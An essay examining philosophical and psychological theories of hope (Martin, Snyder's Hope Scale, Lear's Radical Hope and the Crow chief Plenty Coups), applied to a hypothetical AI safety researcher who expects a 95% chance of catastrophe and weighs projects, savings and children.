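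Martin has good reason not to let the evidence settle these two as well. Bess can learn from earlier trials that the drug helps fewer than one patient in a hundred, but she couldn't learn from another trial whether that chance justifies spending an hour a day imagining recovery. Stonestreet describes Bess as deliberating about what to do with the information, and the answer depends on what else she cares about. Both patients are fully rational if, as Martin suggests is possible, Bess needs a strong hope to keep her life from falling apart and Alan needs his energy to prepare for death.

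Blöser and Stahl think this standard gives too much weight to hope's benefits. If only benefits matter, any hope that cheers a person up is rational as long as it does little harm. They describe a cancer patient who would be better off hoping for a very unlikely recovery but refuses, because she would find such a hope childish and self-absorbed. She seems to have a good reason to refuse. They also describe a political activist whose hope brings her no recognizable benefit and promotes none of her goals, but who would no longer be the person she is without it. Her hope is part of what they call her practical identity, the commitments that make her life seem worth living to her. They think this gives her a reason to hope that doesn't depend on the results of hoping.

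Martin can explain the patient's refusal by counting clear-sightedness among her ends. The activist is harder to explain, although Blöser and Stahl notice that Martin's remark about Bess's life falling apart already suggests something like their own proposal. That proposal carries a risk for people in AI safety. Someone who has thought of herself as an alignment researcher for ten years would have a reason to keep hoping for alignment, and Blöser and Stahl allow that such a reason may outweigh a calculation of costs and benefits. They also accept that people can have reasons to change their identities. A researcher who finds that she could do far more good working on oversight seems to have such a reason.

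### Work, savings and children at 5%

Suppose the researcher has to choose between two projects. Project A is a new way of training AI systems to have safe goals, and it is useful only if alignment proves tractable. Project B is a tool for tracing what went wrong when an AI system fails. Hospitals and banks could use it in the coming years whether or not alignment ever works. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that things will go well if alignment is tractable and not otherwise, so that her credence in both is 5%. The values below are invented:

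| | Value if alignment is tractable | Value if it isn't | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Project B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

She may choose A at her actual credence of 5%. She can plan its later stages, imagine it working and look forward to the first results, while expecting it to fail. If she acted as if success were 60% likely, she would choose A even if B were worth 50. That would be a serious mistake, because B would be ten times better at 5%.

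Another researcher with the same numbers might reasonably choose B if three years without a positive result would drive him out of the field, because a long shot would then serve his goals poorly. The two researchers would differ in the same way as Alan and Bess.

She could also hedge by spending one day a week on B. If value is proportional to time, the expected value falls from 5 to 4.6, but she will have something to show for her work in the 95% of cases where A is useless. This hedge is optional, but she does need a fallback where failure would do avoidable damage. She should keep up the skills that would get her another job. Her hope also doesn't justify her employer in relying on her method, so she should make sure the company doesn't drop its other safeguards because the method might be ready in time.

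Bess's fallback prepares for the likely outcome, and her will provides for people who survive her. The researcher's retirement savings do neither, because she'll need the money only if things go well, and if AI kills everyone, nobody inherits it. Saving for old age is therefore a hopeful plan. If she expects the matter to be settled before she retires, then, ignoring interest, a dollar is worth putting in her pension only if it would do her at least twenty times as much good in old age as it would now. The first dollars may well do that much good, because they would keep her out of poverty, but the last ones probably won't. She may therefore save modestly for retirement, as long as she doesn't put off everything she wants to do until then. An emergency fund doesn't depend on this hope, because it is useful in the meantime.

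People can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who borrows heavily because she expects the world to end before the loan falls due is planning only for the 95% chance of catastrophe, and she'll be in trouble if humanity survives.

A good plan doesn't always show that the hope behind it is reasonable. Blöser and Stahl imagine a chemist who hopes to win a Nobel Prize and saves a little every month for sightseeing when he collects it. Saving may be sensible for him even if he never wins, but that doesn't make his wish for the prize a good reason to save. Similarly, the researcher's emergency fund doesn't show that her hope is reasonable.

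Children are a harder case because a parent can't reverse the decision. The researcher may imagine a daughter at forty and treat her hope for that long life as a reason to try for a child. But the 5% chance doesn't answer her partner's question about what happens if everything ends when the child is nine. She needs a reason that holds even then, such as the belief that nine happy years are worth having. Otherwise, she is relying on the unlikely outcome. Even with such a reason, Martin's standard doesn't settle whether she should have the child, because it is based on the hoper's own ends and the child would bear much of the risk.

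### The same plans at 0.1%

Martin sets no minimum probability for hope, so her account doesn't forbid it at 0.1%, the figure her patients mention. According to Rioux, she thinks that people who criticize hopes for very unlikely things have noticed a practical fault, which is that those who hope would often serve their goals better by giving up the hope.

Plans that take a lot of money or effort are therefore the first to become hard to justify. Project A is now worth 0.1 against B's 3, so the researcher should take B. She may still read about A in the evenings and enjoy imagining that it works, because she gives up little by doing so. If she thought success was worth 10,000, A would lead again by 10 to 3, and people who expect a vast future for humanity do use figures on that scale. A dollar in her pension would have to do her a thousand times as much good later as now, and few dollars could.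 The decision about children may hardly change, because if nine happy years were a sufficient reason at 5%, they are still sufficient at 0.1%.

### Hopes a person disowns

Milona and Stockdale agree with Martin that hope involves some assessment of one's reasons, but they think her account makes hope too reflective. People sometimes hope for things while judging that they shouldn't. In an example from the philosopher Luc Bovens, a man at a car race is deeply ashamed to catch himself fantasizing about a spectacular crash and wanting to sit where one is most likely. Milona and Stockdale add the example of a person who strongly hopes to get back together with an abusive former partner but thinks that doing so would be terrible. On Martin's account, a hoper judges that she has sufficient reason for her hopeful activities, yet neither of these people would defend the hope.

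Philosophers of emotion have faced the same problem with fear. If fear were partly a judgment that something is dangerous, a person who is afraid of flying but knows it is safe would have to believe that flying is both safe and dangerous. Most of these philosophers find that implausible, and many now compare emotions to perceptions. Flying can feel dangerous to someone who knows it is safe, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

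On Milona and Stockdale's perceptual theory, hope works in the same way. A hoper desires an outcome, believes it is possible but not certain, and has hopeful feelings in which the outcome appears encouraging, or appears to give her reasons to pursue it. Bess sees strong reasons to seek a cure, and Alan sees weaker ones. It seems to the man at the race that he has a reason to move closer to the dangerous corner, although he judges that he has none.

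Martin could reply that she is describing hope in its fullest sense, and that disowned hopes are incomplete. Milona and Stockdale answer that nobody considers a fear of flying any less a fear because the passenger disagrees with it. They seem right, since a disowned hope can preoccupy a person for a week.

A better reply starts from Stonestreet's suggestion that incorporation needn't be conscious or deliberate, at least at first. A person may do it and recognize it only when she thinks about it later. The man who moves toward the corner treats his desire as a reason, whatever he says about it. His conduct conflicts with his considered judgment, as when someone on a diet takes a second slice of cake. Stonestreet considers weakness of will as one explanation of such cases, but thinks they would still be a problem for Martin. Alan might say "I can't help hoping", but on Martin's account the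 desire is supposed to be the only part of hope he can't help.

The perceptual theory, then, is the better definition of hope, but Martin's account is more helpful to someone who has to make a plan. The researcher's employer and her partner can ask her to justify acting on her hope, and "it looks encouraging to me" wouldn't satisfy either of them. She has no justification to offer if she disowns the hope, but if she endorses it, she can explain how the plan serves her ends and what she'll do if it fails.

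The two theories also differ on strong hopes at low odds. Milona and Stockdale think a hope can be fitting or unfitting, depending on whether it represents a person's reasons accurately. A cure for Bess would be just as good if its chance were one in a trillion, but she would have far less reason to pursue it, so a strong hope would be overblown. They suspect her hope may be too strong even at 1%, and say her mental energy might be better spent on making the most of the time she has left.

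That last remark sounds like Martin's own standard, since it concerns what would serve Bess's ends. Rioux doubts that fittingness adds anything once we have asked whether the hoper's desire suits its object and whether hoping is practically rational. But the standards can diverge if, for example, the researcher gives a good outcome a 0.1% chance and an intense hope for it keeps her working well on project B. Martin can approve of the hope because it helps her, while Milona and Stockdale can still object that it makes her reasons for pursuing the good outcome seem stronger than they are. Their objection would be worth heeding if she were about to leave B for A.

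### Whether evidence and usefulness count equally

Martin gives priority to practical considerations when judging hope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam McCormick argued in 2017 that evidence and usefulness are intertwined and contribute equally to whether a hope is rational.

Suppose the researcher took her 5% estimate from a podcast and never examined it, but the hope she based on it has made her braver and more productive. Martin can criticize the estimate and still approve of what she does with it. On McCormick's view, her carelessness should count against the hope as much as her productivity counts for it. That seems closer to how a colleague would react, since he probably wouldn't tell her that the hope was fine apart from the number.

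Martin's best reply is that she gives evidence a stricter role than this suggests. However useful a hope is, it doesn't excuse a badly founded credence. Practical considerations take priority only in deciding what to do with a credence once the evidence has settled it. If evidence and practical considerations counted equally, a large enough benefit might make up for a careless estimate, and McCormick would need to explain why it doesn't.

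She does seem right that the two are intertwined. In the example of the two projects, A is the better choice only if the researcher's credence is above 3%. If a careful look at the evidence would lower her credence from 5% to 2%, her carelessness is a practical mistake as well, because she would spend years on the wrong project. She therefore has good reason to check her credence before she starts.

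## Hope as confidence in one's ability and routes: Snyder's psychological theory

In Martin's account, people make plans because they hope, whereas the psychologist C. R. Snyder made the ability to plan part of hope. From 1991 onward, he and his colleagues treated hope as a person's confidence that she can find ways to reach her goals and will keep following them. Most psychological research on hope uses his theory. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of a good AI outcome could have a lot of hope in this sense or almost none.

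### Agency and pathways

Bryant and Cvengros (2004), in *Distinguishing Hope and Optimism*, quote Snyder's definition of hope as a "cognitive set" with two parts. Agency is "goal-directed determination", and pathways are the "planning of ways to meet goals". Suppose the researcher wants to build a test that catches AI systems deceiving their users. She has agency if she feels able to keep working on it, and pathways if she can think of ways to do it, including what to try if her first idea fails. Each part supports the other. Having a second idea makes her more determined to continue, and continuing makes her more likely to look for a third.

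According to *Adaptation and validation of the Adult Dispositional Hope Scale*, hope in Snyder's theory depends on the routes a person perceives, whether or not those routes would lead to the goal. A researcher can therefore be full of hope even if her favorite method rests on a mistake she hasn't noticed.

In this theory, feelings follow from how well a person thinks her pursuit of a goal is going, and then strengthen or weaken her confidence. According to Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2002), the theory predicts that a high-hope person will treat an obstacle as a challenge and look for a way around it. A low-hope person will find it stressful, criticize herself, lose concentration and soon get off track.

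Because Snyder thinks hope requires both agency and pathways, he can explain a case that was awkward for Kwong, the philosopher who thinks that people who hope must see a way to the outcome. The researcher's despairing colleague can list the same survival stories as she can and gives them the same probabilities. Snyder could say that the colleague has pathways but no agency, which fits the way he has let his project drift.

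The explanation works less well for someone who despairs but keeps working hard because he thinks even a 5% chance of saving humanity is worth the effort. He has routes and determination. If those are enough for hope, Snyder has to call him hopeful. If hope also requires confidence of success, he isn't hopeful, but neither is the researcher, who also gives the good outcome a 5% chance.

Snyder seems to have had the more confident attitude in mind. Bury (2017), in *The Psychology of Hope*, quotes him and his colleagues as writing in 1991 that enough agency and pathways should produce a "perception of relatively high probability of goal attainment". The researcher doesn't perceive a high probability that humanity will survive, but she may perceive a high probability that her deception test will succeed, and she spends most of her working day on goals like that.

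### Two questionnaires

Snyder's Adult Hope Scale has twelve statements. Four concern agency, such as "I energetically pursue my goals", and four concern pathways, such as "I can think of many ways to get out of a jam". The other four are unscored fillers that make the questionnaire's purpose less obvious. *Financial Hardship, Hope, and Life Satisfaction Among Un/Underemployed Individuals With Psychiatric Diagnoses* lists all the agency statements. One of them is "I've been pretty successful in life", which someone could truthfully agree with even after giving up hope for the future.

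Psychologists usually measure optimism with the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published in 1985, or with its shorter 1994 revision. They defined optimism as a stable tendency to believe, for whatever reason, that good things will happen rather than bad. A person may trust her own ability, think she is lucky, or expect other people to help her.

| | Adult Hope Scale | Life Orientation Test-Revised |
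|---|---|---|
| Statements | 12, of which 8 count | 10, of which 6 count |
| Answers | 1 (definitely false) to 8 (definitely true) | 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) |
| Possible scores | 8 to 64 | 0 to 24 |
| Example | "There are lots of ways around any problem" | "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best" |

Half of the scored statements in the revised optimism test are pessimistic, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will", and agreeing with them lowers the score. Neither questionnaire divides people neatly into two groups. The John Templeton Foundation (2020) says that optimism comes in degrees, and reports that fewer than a quarter of people disagree with the optimistic statements and agree with the pessimistic ones.

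This kind of optimism differs from the kind the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines, which concerns a particular outcome, so that a person can be optimistic about next week's election and pessimistic about everything else. The questionnaire measures a person's general outlook, mostly on their own life. Someone who expects ten good years and then an AI catastrophe could honestly agree that she expects more good things to happen to her than bad.

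### How far the two traits overlap

Psychologists have good evidence that the hope and optimism questionnaires measure different but closely related things. Bryant and Cvengros gave both to 351 American undergraduates, about three quarters of them women, and used factor analysis to test whether hope and optimism reflect a single outlook on the future or are separate but related traits.

The second explanation fitted the answers slightly better, scoring 0.054 to the first's 0.057 on a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better. The students' total scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. After Bryant and Cvengros corrected for the questionnaires' unreliability, the correlation between the underlying traits rose to 0.80. The square of a correlation is the share of variation two measures have in common, so the traits shared about 64% of their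 variation.

They found a clearer difference in what each trait predicted with the other held constant. Hope predicted self-efficacy, a person's general confidence that she can do what she sets out to do, with a standardized coefficient of 0.77, compared with 0.08 for optimism. Optimism predicted the habit of looking for something good in a bad situation, with a coefficient of 0.78, compared with −0.11 for hope. Neither of the two smaller coefficients was statistically significant.

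The result for self-efficacy helps Snyder by separating his kind of hope from optimism, but it also raises the suspicion that he has mainly measured self-confidence. Bryant and Cvengros found that treating hope, optimism and self-efficacy as three separate traits fit people's answers better than combining them into two or one. They conceded that a measure of behavior, such as persistence, would have been a better test than another set of beliefs.

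*Hope, Goals, and Pathways* (2019) tested the Hope Scale against observers' ratings. People with higher hope were more likely to set goals in ways psychologists have traditionally considered successful.

In the largest of the recent comparisons, *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, Barnfield and Johns (2025) surveyed 1,697 British adults, a broader sample than students, and found a correlation of 0.63 between the two questionnaires. They too found that treating hope and optimism as two traits fitted the answers better than treating them as one. To describe the difference, they quote Gene Alarcon and colleagues, whose 2013 meta-analysis compared the traits. The optimist believes that her future will "somehow" be successful, while the hopeful person believes in her own ability to make it so.

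Psychologists are less sure whether agency and pathways are separate. In Bryant and Cvengros's sample they were separate but correlated at 0.68. But in *Peer relationships as a moderator of the effect of grit on hope*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, all eight statements formed a single factor. Some researchers also still combine hope and optimism. *Positive expectations and health behaviors among the adult population* (2026), a meta-analysis, treats both as "positive expectations". Combining them may be reasonable for predicting who exercises, but it would be a poor way to study someone whose hopes and expectations conflict.

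### What people mean when they say they hope

Bury doubts that a theory based on confidence describes hope at all, because a person who expects to get what she wants seems to have no need to hope for it. His objection goes too far, since a patient can be fairly confident about an operation and still hope that it goes well. But he is right that people often talk about hope when their chances are poor, and several studies of ordinary usage support him.

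In one study, Patricia Bruininks and Bertram Malle (2005) asked people to define hope, optimism, wishing and similar states, and to write about a time they had experienced each one. Hope was closest to wishing. People hoped for things that mattered more to them, were less likely and were less under their control than the things they were optimistic about. They also described hope as an emotion. On Snyder's theory, people should generally have less hope when they have less control.

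*Differentiating hope from optimism by examining self-reported appraisals and linguistic content* found a similar pattern in three experiments. Participants wrote about possible future events that made them feel either hopeful or optimistic. They saw the hopeful events as more uncertain, important, unpleasant and frightening than the optimistic ones. They also said the hopeful events called for more effort, which partly supports Snyder's view that hope involves pursuing goals. The researcher's hope for humanity fits this description well.

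Eddie Tong and colleagues (2010) tested Snyder's two parts of hope by comparing answers to his scales with answers to questions that used the word "hope". Across four studies, people who said they were more hopeful had higher agency scores, but pathways scores made no difference. According to Bury, Tong and colleagues also doubted that the agency statements measure confidence in one's own abilities. They thought the statements might measure a general belief that goals can be reached, which a person could keep even after running out of things to try herself.

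This result counts against Snyder's theory as an account of what people ordinarily call hope. It is less damaging to his theory as an account of how people reach goals, because someone with several routes in mind may do better even if she doesn't feel more hopeful. Reading about a new oversight method, for example, might improve the researcher's plans without making her feel more hopeful.

Agency and pathways also do not cover everything people mean by hope. *Beyond Wills and Ways* followed 190 community college students through a semester and found that spirituality and excitement about the future accounted for part of what they meant by being hopeful. This everyday kind of hope was a better predictor than agency and pathways of how connected the students felt to the college and how far they expected to go in their education.

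James Averill and colleagues (1990) found that most of their participants thought people should hope only for things with slightly more than a 50% chance. By that rule, the researcher shouldn't hope at 5%. But the same participants often broke it, for example by hoping to win the lottery. They seem to have been describing when it is prudent to hope, rather than when they actually do. The study shows that common opinion gives some support to the researcher's critics about how she ought to hope, but it doesn't show that what she feels isn't hope.

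*Giving hope a sporting chance* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2016) examined how hope changes with the odds. Participants included supporters of football teams near the bottom of the table. Optimism rose steadily as people thought success more likely. Among those who cared most about the result, hope rose sharply while the chances were still low, then came closer to optimism as the chances improved. A small chance therefore seems to be enough for strong hope when the outcome matters, as survival presumably matters to the researcher. But football supporters have much less to lose, and they get another season the next year.

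### The researcher's score

Suppose the researcher fills in the Adult Hope Scale and gives every agency statement a 7 and every pathways statement a 6. She scores 52 out of 64. None of the statements mentions AI, so she is never asked about her 95% credence in a bad outcome. She might hesitate over "There are lots of ways around any problem", since she has spent years on a problem that may have no way around it. But if she marked that statement 2 instead of 6, her score would only fall to 48.

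A person can score high on Snyder's hope scale and have a high p(doom) without being inconsistent. She may have good reason to think that she finishes what she starts and copes well with setbacks, and equally good reason to think that companies and governments will mishandle AI. Her competence at her own job is only weak evidence of how well they will handle it.

Her despairing colleague could also score 52. He might run marathons, speak four languages and have raised two children on his own, all with the determination and resourcefulness that the scale measures, and still have given up on humanity. The scale would not detect the most important difference between them, because it measures whether someone is generally hopeful in Snyder's sense, not what he hopes for.

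The scale can also give a low score to someone with a passionate hope. A retired teacher might long for a good AI outcome and give it a 5% chance, but feel she has no way to achieve any of her aims. If she marks every pathways statement 1, she can't score above 36 however determined she is, and if she also marks every agency statement 2, she scores 12. How much she wants humanity to survive doesn't affect her score, though on the standard account she still hopes for it.

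Her friends could still learn something useful from the low score. If she wanted to contribute, they could help her find a route, such as joining a campaign for safety testing or writing to her representative. This is the most practical part of Snyder's theory, because it focuses on goals a person can pursue and the obstacles to them, both of which are easier to change than the odds of human survival.

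### Hope for an outcome one person barely affects

Barnfield and Johns's survey is the most useful evidence on how trait hope relates to outcomes on this scale. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely various events were in the next few years. The most optimistic respondents rated another recession 2.2 points less likely than the least optimistic did, and peace in Ukraine 1.6 points more likely. Hope scores were not clearly related to either rating, or to expectations about poverty or another pandemic. But the most hopeful rated a big promotion for themselves or a family member 3.6 points more likely than the least hopeful did.

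So people can, like the researcher, score high on hope without expecting the world to go well. The pattern had exceptions. When Barnfield and Johns asked whether things would get better or worse after the next general election, hopeful people were more positive about carbon emissions, the climate crisis and the quality of life in Britain.

Hope was also linked to people's expectations of the election. Among respondents who hadn't been shown any polling, Labour and Conservative supporters with the lowest hope scores agreed that a Labour majority was slightly more likely than a Conservative one. Those with the highest scores disagreed widely. The Labour supporters in this group rated their party's chance of a majority about 5 points above the Conservatives', while the Conservatives thought the parties about equally likely to win one. A single voter barely affects a national election, but Barnfield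 and Johns suggest that supporters see winning it as something their side does together.

A good AI outcome could resemble either the recession or the election. If the researcher thinks of it as something that will happen to her, her hope score is probably a poor guide to her credence in it. If she thinks of it as the goal of a movement she belongs to, a high score may go with a higher credence than she would otherwise have, which may or may not be a distortion. The survey can't show how she thinks of it, or whether trait hope causes the higher expectations.

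Someone could adapt the scale to AI. Psychologists have already made versions for work and the environment, and one extension includes help from family or God as well as the person's own efforts. An AI version would have to specify whose agency it measures. The researcher might give her own determination a 7, her laboratory's a 5 and the world's governments' a 2, and adding these up would hide the differences. The scale would also need to measure her credence and her feelings separately, or it would classify every pessimist as lacking hope.

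The studies described here mostly sampled students, members of the public and football supporters, and none sampled people working on AI risk. Surveys of AI researchers' p(doom) measure how likely respondents think catastrophe is, but not whether they hope to avoid it. People who take up AI safety may well score high on Snyder's scale, since choosing to work on a hard problem suggests some confidence in one's own abilities. But years of expecting to fail could also have worn down that confidence, and only a survey of people in the field could show which effect is stronger.

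## Radical hope when the good outcome cannot yet be described

Snyder's theory starts from goals, and most other accounts of hope also assume that a person can say what she is hoping for. This is hard for the AI researcher. She hopes for a future worth having, but people who survive the arrival of very powerful AI may live in ways she cannot describe and might not recognize as good even if she saw them. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear argued that people can hope for such a future. His example was the Crow, a people of what is now Montana, who survived the end of their way of life.

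### The Crow after the buffalo

In the late 1920s Plenty Coups, the last great traditional chief of the Crow, told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer. He offered to say much more about war and horse stealing, but he wouldn't talk about life after the buffalo disappeared and the Crow moved onto a reservation. Shuvera quotes his explanation in *The Chickadee Dream*. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people "fell to the ground, and they could not lift them up again," and added, "After this nothing happened."

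A great deal did happen. Plenty Coups married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times. Lear set aside the obvious explanation, that the old man was depressed. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he tried to work out what Plenty Coups might have meant if the chief was saying something true, but doesn't claim to know what he really meant.

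Lear has reason to be cautious. Just after those words, Plenty Coups reminded Linderman that he had seen what happened to the Crow and already knew this part of the story, so perhaps the chief saw no point in repeating it. But the loss Lear describes was real whether or not Plenty Coups was referring to it.

Crow honor had depended on counting coups, and Public Discourse (2023) gives Linderman's list of ways to do so. The act that brought the most honor was striking an armed enemy with a coup-stick, whip or bow before otherwise harming him. A warrior could also take a living enemy's weapons or steal a horse tied to a lodge in an enemy camp. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who reviewed Lear's book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, writes that a warrior might also plant his stick in the ground in front of the enemy, after which he had to hold that line or die. Lear thinks these acts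 had a practical purpose. The Crow followed the buffalo and had no fixed border, so they needed to make other tribes recognize where their territory currently lay.

On the Crow reservation, the government outlawed tribal warfare and treated stealing horses as a crime. Lear explains the change with the example of a customer trying to order a buffalo burger. The waiter might tell her that she can't have one because the last buffalo is gone. Or restaurants might no longer exist, in which case nothing she said would count as ordering. Similarly, a Crow warrior who planted his stick and ran away had failed, but once intertribal war ended, he couldn't even fail, because touching a Sioux with a stick was no longer an attempt at anything.

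Taylor thinks modern readers underestimate this loss because their lives are divided into separate roles. If classical concerts ended, a violinist would be devastated, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a campaigner. A Crow man had no such alternatives, since even being a father meant handing on a warrior's skills. Women's lives also centered on war. They danced wearing scalps and took honor from their husbands' deeds, and girls as well as boys got their names from a famous man's exploit. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

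Lear takes "nothing happened" to mean that nothing happened that the Crow could tell as part of their own story. The Christian Century's *What does it mean to hope?* quotes him as saying the period left "no importantly first-person narrative to tell".

### The chickadee dream

When Plenty Coups was nine, he went alone into the woods to fast and seek a vision, as many Crow boys did. He dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in the forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The Crow admired the chickadee as a good listener that learned from others. Yellow-Bear, the wisest of the elders, took the dream to mean that white people would take over the country and the buffalo would vanish, but that the Crow might escape the fate of other tribes if they listened and learned as the chickadee did. Yellow-Bear couldn't tell them what sort of life they would have afterward.

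Plenty Coups based his policy on the dream. He led the Crow into an alliance with the United States against the Sioux and other rivals, and then into settled farming. He urged young people to go to university, so that white people couldn't use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. The delegations he took to Washington kept large territories under Crow control.

Lear calls the attitude behind all this radical hope, because its object is a future goodness that "transcends the current ability to understand what it is". His argument that such hope makes sense runs roughly as follows:

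1. The Crow described a good life in terms of hunting and war, and when these ended, they could no longer use those descriptions to decide how to live.
2. No people's concepts cover everything that is good. Human beings are finite, and they often long for things they don't yet understand.
3. So the Crow could lose every description they had of a good life even though a good life was still open to them.
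4. They could therefore hope that something good would emerge, and recognize it only once it had.

The second step is plausible in everyday cases. A child who can't read may want to do whatever her sister is doing with that book. But the step could mean only that there may be goods the Crow can't yet conceive of, which is enough to permit hope on the standard account, or it could mean that the world is good enough for them to expect such goods to come within reach. Lear sometimes seems to mean the second. Newspaper Rock (2007) quotes him as saying that a person with radical hope will "trust sufficiently in the goodness of the world" to endure a time when nobody knows what courage is.

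Plenty Coups's hope was closer to faith, since he believed that God was looking after the Crow. Lear thinks radical hope can do without religion, but Taylor isn't sure it can last without faith in something, such as history or human resilience. According to Stonestreet, Adrienne Martin uses the chief as her main example of secular faith, which she considers a more confident variant of hope. An AI researcher who hopes without optimism lacks that confidence, and the argument for radical hope gives her no reason to acquire it. She can accept that there may be goods she can't conceive of and still think humanity is unlikely ever to reach them.

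### Courage and wishful thinking

Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought cooperating with the government was dishonorable, and a critic could add that Plenty Coups was fooling himself. Lear has to explain why Plenty Coups's hope was courageous even though it led him to give up fighting, which was what the Crow had meant by courage.

Lear does this by making the concept of courage less specific. He thinks courage in general is the ability to act well in the face of risk, including the risk of being wrong about what is good. A coward can't bear to look at what is happening, and a rash person does something dramatic to relieve his feelings. Plenty Coups did neither. He expected the old life to end, and he never fully trusted the government. He said the Crow had chosen the alliance because it was the only course that might save their country, not out of love for the white man.

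Lear doesn't say which chief was right, though Taylor thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups had the better grasp of the situation. Lear does think the policy's results help show that Plenty Coups's hope was courageous, but they are weak evidence. Congress might have taken the land anyway, and that wouldn't have made his hope any more wishful. His actions while the result was uncertain are better evidence, particularly the precautions he took against the people he was cooperating with.

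Lear has since given an example of what fulfilled radical hope might look like. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, spent a year struggling with the Field Museum in Chicago over an exhibition about the Crow, including over who would decide what. The exhibition was the museum's first with a Crow curator. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this as a genuine new use of the concept, one that Plenty Coups could never have imagined but would have understood had he lived to see it.

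### Hope that isn't for anything in particular

Plenty Coups could say that he hoped the Crow would flourish again. The French philosopher Gabriel Marcel described a hope with even less content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished "I hope that...", which names an outcome, from a plain "I hope". In Marcel's example, an invalid who hopes to be healthy by a certain date may despair when the date passes. But he has what Marcel calls absolute hope if he sees that his life could still hold something good even if he never recovers. For Marcel, this hope ultimately depends on faith in God.

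*Reading and Hoping* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, connects Marcel's hope with patience and a refusal to capitulate when life goes badly. Marcel's optimist, by contrast, is convinced that things tend to turn out for the best, a belief he can hold because he views them from a comfortable distance. A sick man who told himself that most people with his illness recover would be this kind of optimist, and he would have little to fall back on if he didn't recover.

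The British philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe describes something similar without God, which he calls pre-intentional hope. Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, such as a hope about a job or an election. Pre-intentional hope is a general sense of how things are with the world. It isn't about anything, but particular hopes only make sense to a person who has it. Someone can therefore lose one particular hope after another and still have pre-intentional hope. In severe depression, a person may lose the sense that anything could be worth hoping for.

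Ratcliffe offers this as another way to understand Plenty Coups. The chief only had to keep this basic orientation when nearly all his particular hopes had gone, not form an extraordinary new hope. This explains how he could carry on better than it explains why he chose farming and lobbying, which required at least a rough aim, such as keeping the land.

The blogger asks how pre-intentional hope differs from optimism. One answer is that optimists expect something good. The researcher might lose hope in oversight, then in a treaty, and then in the other ways humanity could survive, and expect nothing good from any of them. She still has Ratcliffe's kind of hope if a new proposal strikes her as worth reading. A depressed colleague might agree that the proposal has a fair chance but feel that it has nothing to do with him. Telling him to be more hopeful wouldn't help, because people can't summon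 this kind of hope on demand.

### Why such hope is hard to assess by probability

Marcel thinks it is a mistake to ask how likely an absolute hope is to come true. A person who simply hopes doesn't anticipate any event, so there is nothing to assign a probability to. Ratcliffe's orientation can't be assigned a probability either, although people can still ask whether it is healthy or makes life go better.

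Lear's radical hope is different, because "something good will emerge" is either true or false. The researcher can have a credence in it, but she will struggle to justify the number. If she hopes for better oversight, she can list the steps that lead to it and the experiments that would change her mind. She can't do this for a good she can't conceive of, because she doesn't know what would bring it about or what would count as early evidence. She might not notice when it arrived.

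She can at least set a limit. Let S be the claim that people survive, and G the claim that something good emerges for them, whether or not anybody can describe it now. G can't happen without S, so

P(G) = P(S) × P(G | S) ≤ P(S).

If her p(doom) is exactly 95%, made up of a 70% chance of extinction and a 25% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, then P(S) is 30%, the sum of that 25% and her 5% for a good AI outcome. Her credence in G can't exceed 30%, however open-minded she is about unfamiliar goods.

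She had already counted the 5% as good. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that powerless survivors would come to live well in some way she can't foresee, her credence in G is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 7.5%. The extra 2.5% is the chance of something good emerging from a catastrophe, as it did for the Crow, and she doesn't have to call it a good AI outcome.

The one-in-ten figure is the weak point. She might try to base it on what happened to other peoples whose way of life collapsed. Taylor says that such communities have often suffered widespread demoralization, alcohol and drug abuse, and domestic violence. The Crow are a poor guide to the average, since philosophers write about Plenty Coups partly because his people did better than many others. There is also no close precedent for surviving the arrival of very powerful AI, so she should treat the 7.5% as a rough guess and not base plans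 on the difference between it and 5%.

### Impossible or unintelligible

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, argues that Lear confuses two kinds of loss. A way of life can become impossible while the people who lived it still see why it was worth living, or it can become unintelligible, so that they no longer see why anyone would want it. In the first case, they are like a man whose lover has died or left him, who may long to have her back. In the second, they are like a man who has fallen out of love, who can't understand what he saw in her and would be embarrassed if she returned.

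Dreyfus points out that both of Lear's buffalo-burger cases involve impossibility, because the customer can be nostalgic for buffalo in one and for restaurants in the other. The burger would become unintelligible to her only if she became a crusading vegetarian, disgusted by the meal she once built her life around. Dreyfus applies this distinction to a ceremony in which Plenty Coups buried his coup-stick in the grave of the unknown soldier. The chief may have meant that heroic fighting was no longer possible, or he may no longer have understood why people would fight over territory and scalp one another.

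Plenty Coups offered Linderman more stories of war and horse stealing, which suggests that he still found them intelligible. *Adorno on Hope* supports this reading, arguing that he never had to doubt the value of the Crow past and that his hope depended on continuing to affirm it. By Dreyfus's test, then, the Crow suffered a terrible loss but not the most radical kind.

Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, replies that the breakdown was in practical intelligibility, which people overlook when they think in terms of theoretical reason. Plenty Coups could explain counting coups to a visitor, but he couldn't decide how to spend his day by asking what a good warrior would do. This seems a fair reply for the generation that moved onto the reservation. Dreyfus's distinction matters more for their descendants, who might have stopped seeing the point of the old life altogether.

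Sherman (2009) asks in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture* what it means for a nation to go on when it has lost the concepts it lived by for centuries. If the Crow took up farming and sent their children to university, one could say either that they went on or that a different people with the same ancestors replaced them. The leader who praised Sanders in the language of coups treated his people as having gone on. His opinion should count for a lot, but he could express it that way only because the Crow had kept that language.

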